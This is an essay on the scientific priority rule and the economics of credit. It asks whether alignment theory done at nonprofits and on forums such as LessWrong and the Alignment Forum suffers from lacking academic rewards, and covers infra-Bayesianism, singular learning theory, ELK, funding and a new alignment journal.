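# Credit for being first in science, and alignment theory done outside academia

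## What alignment theory is and who does it

In science, the first person to make a result public gets the credit, and jobs, grants and influence tend to follow. Scholars of science call this convention the priority rule. Much of alignment theory, the theoretical work on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, goes on in nonprofits and on internet forums, where credit is a weaker reward or takes a different form. People disagree about whether that matters.

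The contrast between professors who publish in journals and alignment theorists who write online, sometimes under pseudonyms, is one of degree, and it varies a lot from one researcher to the next. Many alignment theorists post preprints (dated public manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed) and publish at conferences, and some hold professorships. Their forum posts also carry dates and names.

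### Three examples of the work

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system "is trying to do what a human wants it to do". Alignment theorists work on this problem using definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments, while other alignment researchers run experiments on particular models.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel originated infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should learn and act in a world too complicated for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for such an agent require the true world to be on the list. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026)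 explains that this is implausible outside the laboratory, because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that specify only part of what will happen. It works out the lowest expected value that the hypotheses allow for each course of action, then takes the action for which that value is highest.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) is an example of this line of work. It studies a game in which a learner picks an option each round and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis permits. The learner's regret is how far its earnings fall short of what a player who knew the hypothesis from the start could guarantee. For one special case, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which computer scientists count as fast. Its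 regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general versions of the game are NP-hard, so hardly anyone expects a fast algorithm for them.

Singular learning theory is older. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has worked on it for more than two decades, and a nonprofit named Timaeus, together with researchers at several universities, applies it to neural networks. Their starting point is that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. According to the theory, after *n* training examples Bayesian inference will favour approximately the solution with the lower value of *n*·ℓ + λ·log *n*, where ℓ is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. A simple solution can therefore be favoured over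 a more accurate but complicated one until there are enough examples. In an invented case where the simple solution's error is 0.01 higher and its λ is 10 lower, it is favoured until about 9,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the case where the simple solution is the misaligned one. The mathematics covers Bayesian inference, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Some experiments suggest that the first is a good guide to the second, but this is still a hypothesis.

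The third example is an unsolved problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named it "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) in a December 2021 report, and ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a machine-learning system predicts extremely well what they will show over the next hour. If it predicts that they will show the diamond in place, the diamond may stay where it is, or a thief may tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The predictor may well contain the information that distinguishes these cases, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

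### Who does it in late 2026

ARC is still one of the main organisations doing this work. Its founder, Paul Christiano, returned as executive director in 2026. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of a trained network's behaviour, which it aims to use to predict how the network will behave in new situations and train it accordingly. Christiano thinks there is about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time, and that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

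The largest newcomer is Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported in mid-June, in *Import AI 461*, that researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had formed it. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and the founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted them $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution advertises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities.

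CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, is Kosoy's group and is much smaller. It consisted of Kosoy and Appel when Kosoy posted *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* on the funding site Manifund, asking for donations to hire a third researcher. The request raised nothing. The group had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, which came from a British government research agency, a donor lottery, two grant-making funds and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit. Some of that money went to Kosoy personally rather than through CORAL. At that rate of spending, the unconditional part of Resolution's grant would fund CORAL for 270 years.

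People often mention CORAL together with ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit through which Kosoy draws a salary, but the two are now less closely linked. ALTER (2026) says that it works mainly on AI policy and standards, and that CORAL is substantively separate, with its own funding until roughly the end of 2027.

Individuals and groups outside these organisations also receive grants. UK AISI says the first round of the Alignment Project, a fund run by its Alignment Team, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute then announced 60 grantees. The fund holds £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and supports work in many fields, including complexity theory, economic theory and game theory.

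Other alignment theorists are professors, company researchers or both. The new Alignment Journal has Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT on its boards. Benjamin Van Roy, another board member, has a chair at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a professor at Toronto and works on OpenAI's safety team. They serve alongside Christiano, Irving and Kosoy. The boards show that some prominent alignment theorists have university posts, but they are a poor guide to how many theorists do overall, because journals recruit people with standing.

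### How the forums work

Much of the discussion takes place on two linked websites. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning, and his concern with AI drew in many readers who shared it. Anyone can open an account with an email address and a username, which can be a pseudonym. LessWrong's moderators review newcomers' first submissions and reject those they think do not fit. This screening affects even well-known researchers. Resolution's founders listed themselves alphabetically on their launch post, except that they put Irving first because listing a less established account first would have meant a lengthy screening.

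Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and can choose to cast a stronger vote. The total is the post's or comment's karma, and a user's karma is the sum over everything they have written. Votes from users with more karma count for more. An upvote officially means "I want to see more of this", which is slightly different from "this is correct"; comments have a separate vote for agreement. The front page ranks posts by a mixture of karma and recency, so most posts drop down it within days, and one user has complained that this discourages late comments. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to email to subscribers, who numbered over 30,000 in January 2025. Users with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban people from commenting there, which gives them some power over their critics.

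The Alignment Forum is the narrower of the two sites. According to the EA Forum, it opened on 29 October 2018 and replaced an earlier Agent Foundations Forum from around 2015. The LessWrong team built it. Its founders wrote at its launch that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they expected an online forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review.

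Only members can post to the AI Alignment Forum without review. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, put their number at between 50 and 100. To become a member, a candidate needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. A non-member's LessWrong post can reach the Alignment Forum if a member promotes it or the author submits it. Authors who submit a post get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. In the meantime, anyone can read and criticise the post on LessWrong. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, with a separate karma score for each site.

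Every post has a date. LessWrong, for example, lists ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge as posted at 8:09 pm on 14 December 2021. For settling who said something first, that date is about as good as a preprint's. However, the author can edit a post after it appears, so later readers may not see the original text.

### What a journal, tenure and a citation do for an academic

A journal publishes a fixed version of a paper. The Alignment Journal's editors describe what they publish as a permanent, citable version of record, and, as at most journals, authors cannot publish the same work elsewhere. An editor also sends the manuscript to a few experts, who look for errors and advise on whether to accept it. Acceptance then serves as a signal to people who will never read the paper or could not follow it. In computer science, selective conferences do much of this job.

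Tenure is a post that a university can take away only for serious cause. A typical American university decides whether to grant it after about six years, based on the candidate's publications and letters from outside experts. Until then, a young academic has a strong reason to produce work that a tenure committee will count. Afterwards, the professor's salary is safe, and they can spend years on work that may produce no results.

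Authors cite earlier work to acknowledge that they used or responded to it. Citations lead readers back to the source, and they also serve as a rough score because databases such as Google Scholar count them. Hiring committees and grant-makers look at the totals, even though they are often told not to.

A researcher at a nonprofit doesn't face a tenure decision but has to satisfy a funder, often within a year or two. Reputation still matters there. Resolution's founders gave two reasons why they expected to attract good theorists, and one was the scientific reputation of their senior people. They mentioned that one of these people, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Murfet gave up job security when he left, but he kept the reputation he had earned in academia.

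### How far the two worlds overlap

Kosoy, who runs a small laboratory on grants, is also the sole author of "Ambiguous Online Learning", a paper listed in the *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, a selective academic meeting. Her affiliation there is the Technion, a university in Haifa. Her October 2026 preprint with Pathak lists both the Technion and CORAL, and cites a forum post she wrote in 2018. The position paper on singular learning theory also has mixed affiliations, with four of its eight authors listing Timaeus and the other four listing only universities.

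Academics also credit theory developed outside academia, though not always smoothly. Fourteen of the fifteen authors on the infra-Bayesian implementation by Aryal and colleagues list a university affiliation, and a workshop at an academic conference accepted the paper. For the theory, they cite forum posts from 2020, some under the name Appel and one under Appel's pseudonym, "Diffractor", so a citation index organized by name would list Appel as two people.

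A single organisation can publish both formal papers and informal documents. ARC has published a formal academic paper on hidden backdoors in machine-learning models. Its report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is much better known on the forums, was a Google document linked from a LessWrong post. Christiano warned at the start of the follow-up that it was "not a polished product intended to be understandable to many people".

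## How credit for being first leads researchers to publish

Researchers can usually keep a finding to themselves for a time. ARC could have shown its report on eliciting latent knowledge only to its own staff, and a university physicist can withhold a new measurement for months. Academic scientists mostly publish instead, often in a hurry and without being paid for the paper. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, attributed this to how science rewards researchers. The paper became a book chapter in 1987, and Dasgupta and David (1994) expanded the argument in *Toward a new economics of science*.

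In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton documented how much, and for how long, scientists have cared about being first. When Galileo saw Saturn as a "triple star" in 1610, he announced it in an anagram, which secured his claim without telling his rivals what he had seen. Merton thought that science as an institution would suffer if it repeatedly gave credit to the wrong people. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, object that he left it unclear how. Their own answer starts from the question of who will pay for knowledge that anyone can use, which the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow had raised in 1959 and 1962.

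### Why markets pay too little for knowledge

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to stop anyone from using, so markets supply too little of it. Knowledge clearly has the first property. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle, which can light another without losing any of its own light. Teaching someone calculus may be expensive, but they can then use it indefinitely without leaving less of it for others. The value of an idea to society is therefore the sum of what it is worth to everyone who uses it, and no single buyer will pay that much.

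Ideas are also hard to sell. A buyer wants to know what an idea is before paying for it, but once told, the buyer has much of what was for sale. Arrow thought this problem was worst for fundamental research, because it may be useful in fields the seller knows nothing about.

The second property, difficulty of exclusion, holds less firmly. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that secrecy, patents and copyright keep people from using knowledge, so even written-down knowledge becomes a public good only when somebody publishes it. Their argument mainly concerns such knowledge. Researchers also have skills that they pass on by demonstration or cannot pass on at all, and a rule about publication presumably does less to make those available.

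A society can pay for knowledge in three ways, according to Barba Navaretti and colleagues. The government can run its own laboratories and let everyone use the findings. It can grant patents and copyrights, so that producers can charge for the use of their work. Or it can subsidise producers on condition that they give the results away, which is roughly how universities work. If everyone could observe the same facts and write complete contracts, all three would be equally efficient. But funders cannot observe everything, least of all how hard a researcher is working.

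### Why the reward goes to whoever is first

A university can check that its staff turn up at the laboratory, give their lectures and supervise their students, but it cannot easily check whether they are thinking hard. Results are an imperfect guide to effort because they depend partly on luck. But if funders paid for effort, researchers could slack and say that they had worked hard on a difficult problem, and nobody could refute them. Barba Navaretti and colleagues think this is one reason scientists who fail at a hard problem get sympathy but not admiration.

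That leaves payment for results, which David compares with paying coal miners. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, so the second miner should get about the same pay, but a second paper that repeats the first is worth much less. Repetition has some value as a check on whether the finding is reliable, but if a funder paid full price for it, researchers would repeat results often. The funder therefore wants to pay for novelty. Other researchers can judge whether a result is new and correct only if they can see it, so the researcher has to disclose the result to collect the reward.

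Under the priority rule, a scientist who publishes a finding gives up exclusive possession of it and in return gets a recognised claim to have found it. Barba Navaretti and colleagues call this claim a form of intellectual property and the arrangement "a remarkable social innovation".

The same reasoning explains why the rule is so harsh. Tennis tournaments reward the runner-up, but science usually does not, because once the winner has published, anyone can copy the result and claim to have reached it independently, and it is hard to establish how far behind the losers were. Barba Navaretti and colleagues allow for exceptions, since word of half-finished work gets around and eventual losers often publish progress reports along the way. The biologist Peter Medawar was confident that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly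 Linus Pauling.

If scientists were paid only for being first, few people without private wealth could afford the job, since someone could work well for ten years and never be first to a discovery. Borrowing against future discoveries would not help much, because the lender, like a funder, would not know whether the borrower was working. The usual solution is to give scientists a fixed salary regardless of results, plus a variable reward for results that peers judge significant. In universities, teaching justifies the fixed salary. Arrow described the fit between teaching and research as "something of a lucky accident" for the economy.

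Alignment nonprofits also pay salaries, though from grants rather than teaching. Their researchers therefore receive the fixed part of the reward, and the disagreement is about how much of the variable part they receive, and from whom.

### Who judges the results

Administrators and donors usually lack the expertise to decide which results deserve the variable reward, so they rely on the researcher's peers. David argues that relying on peers affects which problems researchers choose as well as whether they publish. Peers value work that helps them with their own, so a researcher who wants their esteem has a reason to work on questions whose answers other researchers can use. A company's researchers have more reason to care about what will improve its products.

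An earlier historical essay, *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001), traces the reliance on peers to the princely courts of the late Renaissance. Economists use "open science" to mean research whose findings are disclosed and free to use, and whose authors are rewarded with credit. Little in medieval Europe favoured it. Alchemists guarded their knowledge, craftsmen their recipes, and merchants their trade routes. In the sixteenth century natural philosophers began to use more advanced mathematics, and the nobles who employed them could no longer tell good work from bad, so they risked sponsoring a fraud or, much worse, a heretic.

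These patrons left the judging to other mathematicians. Mathematicians formed networks of correspondence, posed public challenges and held open contests. Disclosure also suited many patrons, because they employed scholars partly for display and could not show off a secret discovery. Galileo urged his patron, Cosimo II de' Medici, to send telescopes to other rulers so they could see the moons of Jupiter, which Galileo had named after the Medici. Competition between courts also gave scholars better terms than a single ruler would have had to offer.

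David offers this history because the economic argument explains why a society would benefit from the priority rule, but not how the rule arose. No authority designed it, and a practice can be useful without having arisen for that reason. The courtly account is a thesis about a complicated period, not a test of the theory. Still, a philanthropist who cannot follow a proof about infra-Bayesian agents has the same difficulty as the patron, and also has to ask someone who can.

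Barba Navaretti and colleagues acknowledge that relying on peers has drawbacks. Specialists develop a private language that speeds up their discussions but makes it harder for outsiders to join. They may also have an interest in keeping established ideas dominant, since their standing depends on having mastered them.

### Science and Technology as two reward systems

Dasgupta and David proposed to distinguish science from technology by what each community does with its findings. People in science disclose their findings and compete for credit, while people in technology keep theirs secret or patent them, and compete for profit. Earlier economists had tried to separate the two by how abstract the knowledge was, how practical it was, or who paid for it, but Dasgupta and David found these criteria deficient. Later versions of their argument capitalize the names of the two communities, as Science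 and Technology.

Either system can produce the same knowledge or the same method. Barba Navaretti and colleagues classify a government laboratory that does secret military research as Technology, although taxpayers fund it. They also think the two systems suit different kinds of contract. When research is very risky, or the researcher is very averse to risk, the efficient contract is close to a fixed fee, as in a university. Otherwise, the efficient contract gives the researcher almost all of the product's value, as a patent may do for an inventor.

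Sometimes researchers have reasons both to publish a result and to keep it secret. A team at Bell Laboratories discovered the point-contact transistor in late December 1947. The company wanted to understand the device better before applying for patents, but two of the inventors, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, had an interest in publishing quickly to establish priority. Bell filed the first patent application in February 1948 but kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before Bardeen and Brattain's paper appeared in the *Physical Review*. By one estimate, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor once they knew it was possible.

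Disclosure benefits Science as a whole by making a finding available to people who may have the skill or equipment to use it in ways the discoverer could not. It also lets other experts look for mistakes, so later researchers can build on the finding with less risk. A company cares less about outside checking as long as its product works and earns money.

On these definitions, a nonprofit alignment organisation belongs to Science as much as a university department does if it publishes its findings and its staff advance by impressing other researchers. If it publishes but its staff advance in some other way, the classification is less clear, because it has the norm of disclosure without the incentive that, in Dasgupta and David's account, supports the norm. How researchers earn a living might matter here. Barba Navaretti and colleagues suggest, in passing and without testing it, that logicians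 in medieval India shared less than European monks because they had to attract patrons and pupils, whereas the Church supported the monks.

### When it pays to publish now

The argument so far explains why a researcher would publish at all, but rivals are the reason to publish this month rather than next year. A small model, invented for this report as an illustration, separates these two reasons.

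A researcher has a finished result. Publishing it first brings credit worth *V*. If a rival publishes the same result first, which scientists call being scooped, the researcher keeps only a share *s* of that credit. The chance that a rival publishes in any given month is *h*. Another month of secrecy is worth *g*, because the researcher can use it to get ahead on the follow-up work. Waiting a month then costs *h*(1 − *s*)*V* on average, and the researcher should publish now if

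*h*(1 − *s*)*V* > *g*.

Suppose that *V* is 100, *s* is 0.79, *h* is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5. By waiting a month, the researcher runs a one-in-twenty risk of losing 21 units of credit. The expected loss of 1.05 is more than the 0.5 gained from secrecy, so the researcher publishes. If either the credit is worth only 20 or the monthly chance of a rival is one in a hundred, with the other values unchanged, the expected loss falls to 0.21 and it is better to wait.

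An outsider would see the same delay in the last two cases, but getting the researcher to publish at once would take different increases in credit. The credit would have to rise from 20 to about 48 where it is low, and from 100 to about 240 where rivals are rare.

The share *s* also matters a good deal. Under the strictest version of the priority rule, the loser gets nothing, so *s* is zero and the researcher would publish immediately in all three cases. The figure of 0.79 is much higher because economists have measured moderate penalties for being scooped.

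A researcher who waits may eventually publish. As the follow-up work gets done, another month of secrecy becomes worth less, and the researcher publishes when its value drops below 0.21. If the credit, *V*, were zero, the researcher in this model would have no reason to publish at all. Competition adds a reason to publish soon.

Researchers also have reasons to publish that the model leaves out. A tenure deadline or an expiring grant gives them a reason to publish soon even without a rival, and some publish because they want others to help solve the problem. The model also treats *h* as a fact about the field, and in a small field it may be low no matter how much credit is worth. When Kosoy and Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, presumably very few people could have scooped them, and a professorship would not have changed that.

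### Races and crowding

The priority rule has drawbacks, which its defenders acknowledge. Who makes a discovery matters much more to each scientist than to society, so several teams may spend years on the same result when one or two would have been enough. AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science*, a summary of Dasgupta and David's 1994 paper, lists this mismatch among the problems they concede, along with poor coordination of the timing of research, which central funders may find hard to correct. They think shared norms among people who deal with one another repeatedly limit many of these inefficiencies, and they warn that even small changes to the system could do unexpected harm. A race can also tempt people to publish before they have checked their work properly.

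Competing teams also tend to choose similar projects. In a 1987 model by Dasgupta and the economist Eric Maskin, rival teams within one institution choose a narrower range of projects than would be best for society. Barba Navaretti and colleagues see this as a reason to keep both Science and Technology, since two systems with different aims will back different projects.

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, model how researchers decide whether to join a race to solve a famous problem. In their example, three specialists in ancient languages can try to decode a sequence of symbols found in a cave. Whoever succeeds gets 20 and the others get nothing. Each entrant loses 4 at the start to preparation and gives up some ordinary research while the race lasts. The three differ in "scientific capital", meaning skill, staff, money and contacts. Alice has 10, Bob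 has 5 and Carol has 4. An entrant's chance of winning is their share of the entrants' total capital.

With the paper's other numbers filled in, an entrant can expect 15 times that share, minus the 4. Alice on her own would come out 11 ahead. If Bob joins, he can expect to gain 1, and Alice's expected gain falls to 6. Carol would lose about 0.8 by joining them, so she stays out. (Alice and Carol without Bob would also be stable, but Bergstrom and colleagues consider that outcome less plausible, since Bob is the stronger competitor.)

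Bob gains 1 by entering and costs Alice 5, so together they are 4 worse off, but the expected time to a solution falls from a half to a third of a unit of time. Bob has no reason to weigh that loss against the faster solution. Whether his entry is good for society depends on how badly people need the answer. A faster answer may well be worth the money during an epidemic, but that is harder to argue when the question is about symbols in a cave.

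### Whether it pays to share partial results

A researcher halfway to a big discovery is in a more difficult position, because publishing the first half helps others complete the second. Barba Navaretti and colleagues say that scientists are reluctant to disclose partial results, in case rivals use them to reach the more important ones. In 1994 Dasgupta and David had already described a tension between full disclosure and the "individualistic competitive urge to win priority races".

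The priority rule gives scientists every reason to announce a discovery once they have made it. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2015) argues that before then, the rule gives them a strong reason to hide their data, techniques and early hypotheses. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would do better if everyone shared, but each does better by withholding. Strevens concludes that scientists need something like a social contract, a norm of sharing that they would all agree to have enforced.

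Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replies that scientists often benefit from sharing even without such a contract. (The "communism" in both titles is Merton's name for the norm that findings belong to the scientific community.) Many big discoveries consist of smaller ones that scientists can publish separately and get credit for. Publishing them can be risky. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser before anyone had built one. They seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred on other teams, but they did get credit for the theory.

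In Heesen's model, scientists race to complete a series of stages in order. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next one. Publishing also earns the scientist credit for any earlier stages that nobody has yet published. Completion times follow an exponential distribution, so a scientist who has already spent a long time on a stage is no closer to finishing it.

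Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a problem with two equally hard stages, each worth 16 units of credit, and one of them has just finished the first. If the leader publishes, they get 16 for certain and an even chance of another 16, which averages 24. If the leader hides the result, the rival still has to finish the first stage, and the leader has an even chance of finishing the second stage before that happens and collecting all 32. Otherwise, the rival publishes the first stage, and the leader has an even chance at the remaining 16, which is worth 8 on average. Hiding the result therefore averages 20, so it is better to publish.

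Suppose the second stage is three times as quick to finish but its credit stays at 16, as in one of Heesen's examples. Publishing still brings 24. A leader who hides the result now has a three-in-four chance of collecting all 32 before the rival catches up, which raises the average credit from hiding to 26. Hiding is therefore better, and in this example both scientists end up doing it.

Heesen's general condition for sharing is called Proportional Credit. Let *c* be the credit for a stage and λ the speed at which a scientist completes it, so that 1/λ is the expected time and *c*·λ is the credit per unit of expected time. For every scientist, *c*·λ must be at least as high for each earlier stage as for any later one. Heesen proves that if this condition holds, rational credit-seekers will publish every stage as soon as they complete it, however many competitors there are and whether or not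 they know what the others have finished in secret.

The result also holds when the competitors are unevenly matched. In another example, one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both share, the fast one can expect 24 units of credit and the slow one 8. Withholding would reduce the fast one's expected credit to 23.25 and the slow one's to 5.75. The scientists don't have to be perfectly rational either. If they occasionally try a different strategy and keep it when it earns more credit, they will end up sharing nearly all the time, provided they experiment rarely enough.

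The disagreement depends largely on how science divides credit between early and late stages. Heesen admits that Proportional Credit may fail, because scientists tend to reward a contribution for its value to society and not for its difficulty, and whoever completes the final stage may get an outsized share. In such cases Strevens's pessimism looks right. Heesen proposes testing the two explanations by looking at who complains most about a secretive scientist. If sharing rests on a social contract, it should be the scientist's direct competitors, since they have kept to the contract. If sharing rests on credit, those competitors gain from the secrecy, and the complaints should come from people working on neighbouring problems.

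Heesen's model also differs from Strevens's in assuming that somebody always completes the project. Strevens allows for the possibility that nobody does, and assumes that sharing improves everyone's chances. Heesen considers Strevens's approach more realistic, and leaves open whether credit for partial results would still be enough to make people share if the project might fail. This is a serious gap for alignment theory, because even Christiano expects ARC to fall short of its most ambitious goals.

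In a model by Bergstrom and colleagues, allowing scientists to publish partial results can delay the full solution, even when scientists do share them. Heesen assumes that competitors cannot leave the race, but real scientists can. If partial results earn credit, some people may complete the easy stages, collect the credit and go back to their usual work, when they would have stayed to the end if only the full solution had counted. Bergstrom and colleagues show that this delay is possible, but not how often it happens.

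Some useful material, including raw data, details of method and half-formed hypotheses, is too slight to publish in any journal. Strevens objects that credit for publications will not lead scientists to share it. Heesen largely agrees, but doubts that scientists have a norm of sharing it. In surveys, more than 90 per cent of scientists accept that they should share their results, but far fewer share material that is too minor or too detailed for a paper. Heesen suggests that anyone who wants to change this should give credit for smaller publications and for sharing the details.

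## The case that alignment theory suffers without academic credit

*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) gives a stylised account of conversations between David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, and AI safety researchers outside academia. Krueger told them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning conferences. They replied that this was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When Krueger pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they agreed, but said they didn't know how to write such papers and had neither the time nor the motivation to learn. Krueger concluded that this was an incentive problem.

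A university would have given these researchers a reason to write the papers. People who share Krueger's view think that nonprofits and forums replace each part of the academic reward with something weaker, and that this makes the research worse. Krueger was talking about AI safety in general, but the argument may apply more strongly to alignment theory. Outsiders can at least compare an experiment's numbers with other people's, but to trust a long proof they have to check it or take an expert's word for it.

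### What replaces each part of the academic reward

At a nonprofit, a fixed salary protects researchers from bad luck only until the grant paying for it ends. A funder who cannot tell bad luck from idleness may not renew the grant of a project that has produced nothing, so pay can still depend on results from one grant to the next. A tenured theorist can spend a third year repairing a proof, but a theorist at a group like CORAL, which drew on five sources of money in one year, has to consider whether a repaired proof or a new idea would look better in the next application. Young academics face similar pressure, but it eases with tenure.

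Karma is the most visible variable reward on a forum. Most votes probably arrive within days, before anyone has had time to check a long proof. Social media offers a similar reward. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences if their standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

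A funder's approval is worth much more to a theorist than karma, because funders pay salaries. But funders judge theorists partly on what they plan to do and seem likely to achieve, and few funders support this work. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. A theorist who has convinced one such funder has little financial reason to convince strangers.

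Without academic credit, researchers have to rely on their reputation among colleagues. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet "a random person from the internet". The opinion of colleagues who know the work well may even be a more accurate measure of it than a citation count. But a mathematician in another country won't know that opinion, and it is hard to put on an application for a university post.

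Journal editors try to choose reviewers for their expertise, while on a forum the reviewers are whoever comments. In early 2023 a LessWrong post, *Review AI Alignment posts*, asked readers to assess the best alignment posts of 2021. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was not optimistic. Shah expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, and thought forum commenters were not very good at engaging with details. Shah had written several technical reviews in public but gave other authors feedback in private, and guessed that making this feedback public would take perhaps ten times the work, because it would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds and Shah would hold it to a higher standard. Private feedback like this helps the author, but neither the author nor the reviewer gets credit for it because nobody else sees it.

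The last part of the reward is a record of who was first. The date on a forum post provides one, but the author gets credit only if later researchers find the post and cite it. One commenter on Krueger's post warned that people who write up ideas only on LessWrong are vulnerable to having them stolen, and will "definitely get fewer citations". The commenter gave no figures, and academics sometimes cite forum posts, as Aryal and colleagues did for infra-Bayesianism. But someone outside the forum who rediscovers a result and publishes it at a conference will probably get most of the citations, perhaps without knowing the post exists.

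### Shimi's argument for a journal

In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi (2021) began by asking where an author should send a good piece of alignment research. Some of this research suits a machine-learning conference. Other work is hard to get accepted there, and Shimi's examples include *Logical Induction*, which is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

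Shimi argued that authors struggle to get good feedback and that the work is scattered. Conference reviewers will probably say something useful, but they are unlikely to assess a paper as alignment researchers would, and an author who publishes only a preprint or forum post may get no deep feedback. Without a central, peer-reviewed source, most readers follow the Alignment Forum and a few researchers they already know, so they may miss new ideas from anyone else. Shimi proposed a journal with an editor from each of the big alignment organisations and at least one reviewer per paper from a different part of the field.

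This is only half of the case about credit, because Shimi did not want the journal to give much of it. Shimi feared importing academia's pressure to "publish or perish", and argued that the journal would not create it as long as publication wasn't tied to jobs or funding. If Dasgupta and David are right, that tie is why academics go to the trouble of publishing. Shimi's journal would give authors better comments and more readers, which would be reason enough for some, but it would not help them earn a living. The founders of the Alignment Journal take the opposite view. In their first announcement, in early 2026, they promised to make writing, editing and reviewing for the journal "credibly status-accruing".

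One commenter on Shimi's post doubted that the problem was big enough yet to justify a new journal. The commenter guessed that only about two great papers a year failed to get into the top AI journals, and wanted the number to pass 20 first. But a count of rejected papers leaves out those that nobody wrote and those that their authors changed to suit the venue. The commenter acknowledged some pressure to write more conventional papers, but thought it was acceptable in exchange for being in a prestigious field.

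### What the journal's founders say about existing venues

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced that the journal opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, had already helped run a trial version, the proceedings of an alignment conference called ILIAD. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe a gulf between academics and alignment researchers. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, neglect earlier literature and often redo work that already exists, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, care too much about credentials and avoid the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

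Before launching the journal, its founders reviewed the places where an alignment theorist might publish and found a problem with each. Traditional journals cover the right range of subjects, from mathematics to philosophy, but they are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors and reviewers often don't know the alignment literature or the problems that motivate it.

Machine-learning conferences are faster, but the founders think they favour short-term gains in AI capabilities over conceptual understanding, and often have no place for work outside conventional computer science. Their reviewers come from a limited pool and are rushed and weakly motivated. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which has no stake in the argument about alignment, made a related complaint in October when it stopped reviewing papers in one annual batch. Because the organisers had to assign all the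 reviewers at once, they chose them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. The alignment researchers Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel did no better in their own trial, in which they assigned reviewers at random from among the authors and took more than eight months to publish nine papers.

Workshops sometimes host good alignment research, but they are expensive to attend and do little to filter out weak papers. They also don't provide the formal publications that an academic career requires.

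The founders' last category is informal publication, meaning preprints, organisations' own reports and forum posts. It is extremely fast, and a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but less popular ones often get no deep expert review. Universities do not count comments on a forum post as reviewing, so the experts who write them are generally not rewarded for their time.

These are the opinions of people who were about to offer an alternative, and they did not measure any of the faults they listed. Their explanation for the faults is easier to assess. According to the Alignment Journal, peer review is a public good, and there is too little of it "because individual reviewers are poorly incentivized". This applies the economists' argument about knowledge to the work of checking it. Suppose a reviewer spends ten hours finding the errors in a proof, and the report saves thirty readers an hour each.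 The review saves more time than it takes, but the reviewer loses ten hours, so it isn't worth writing for the reviewer.

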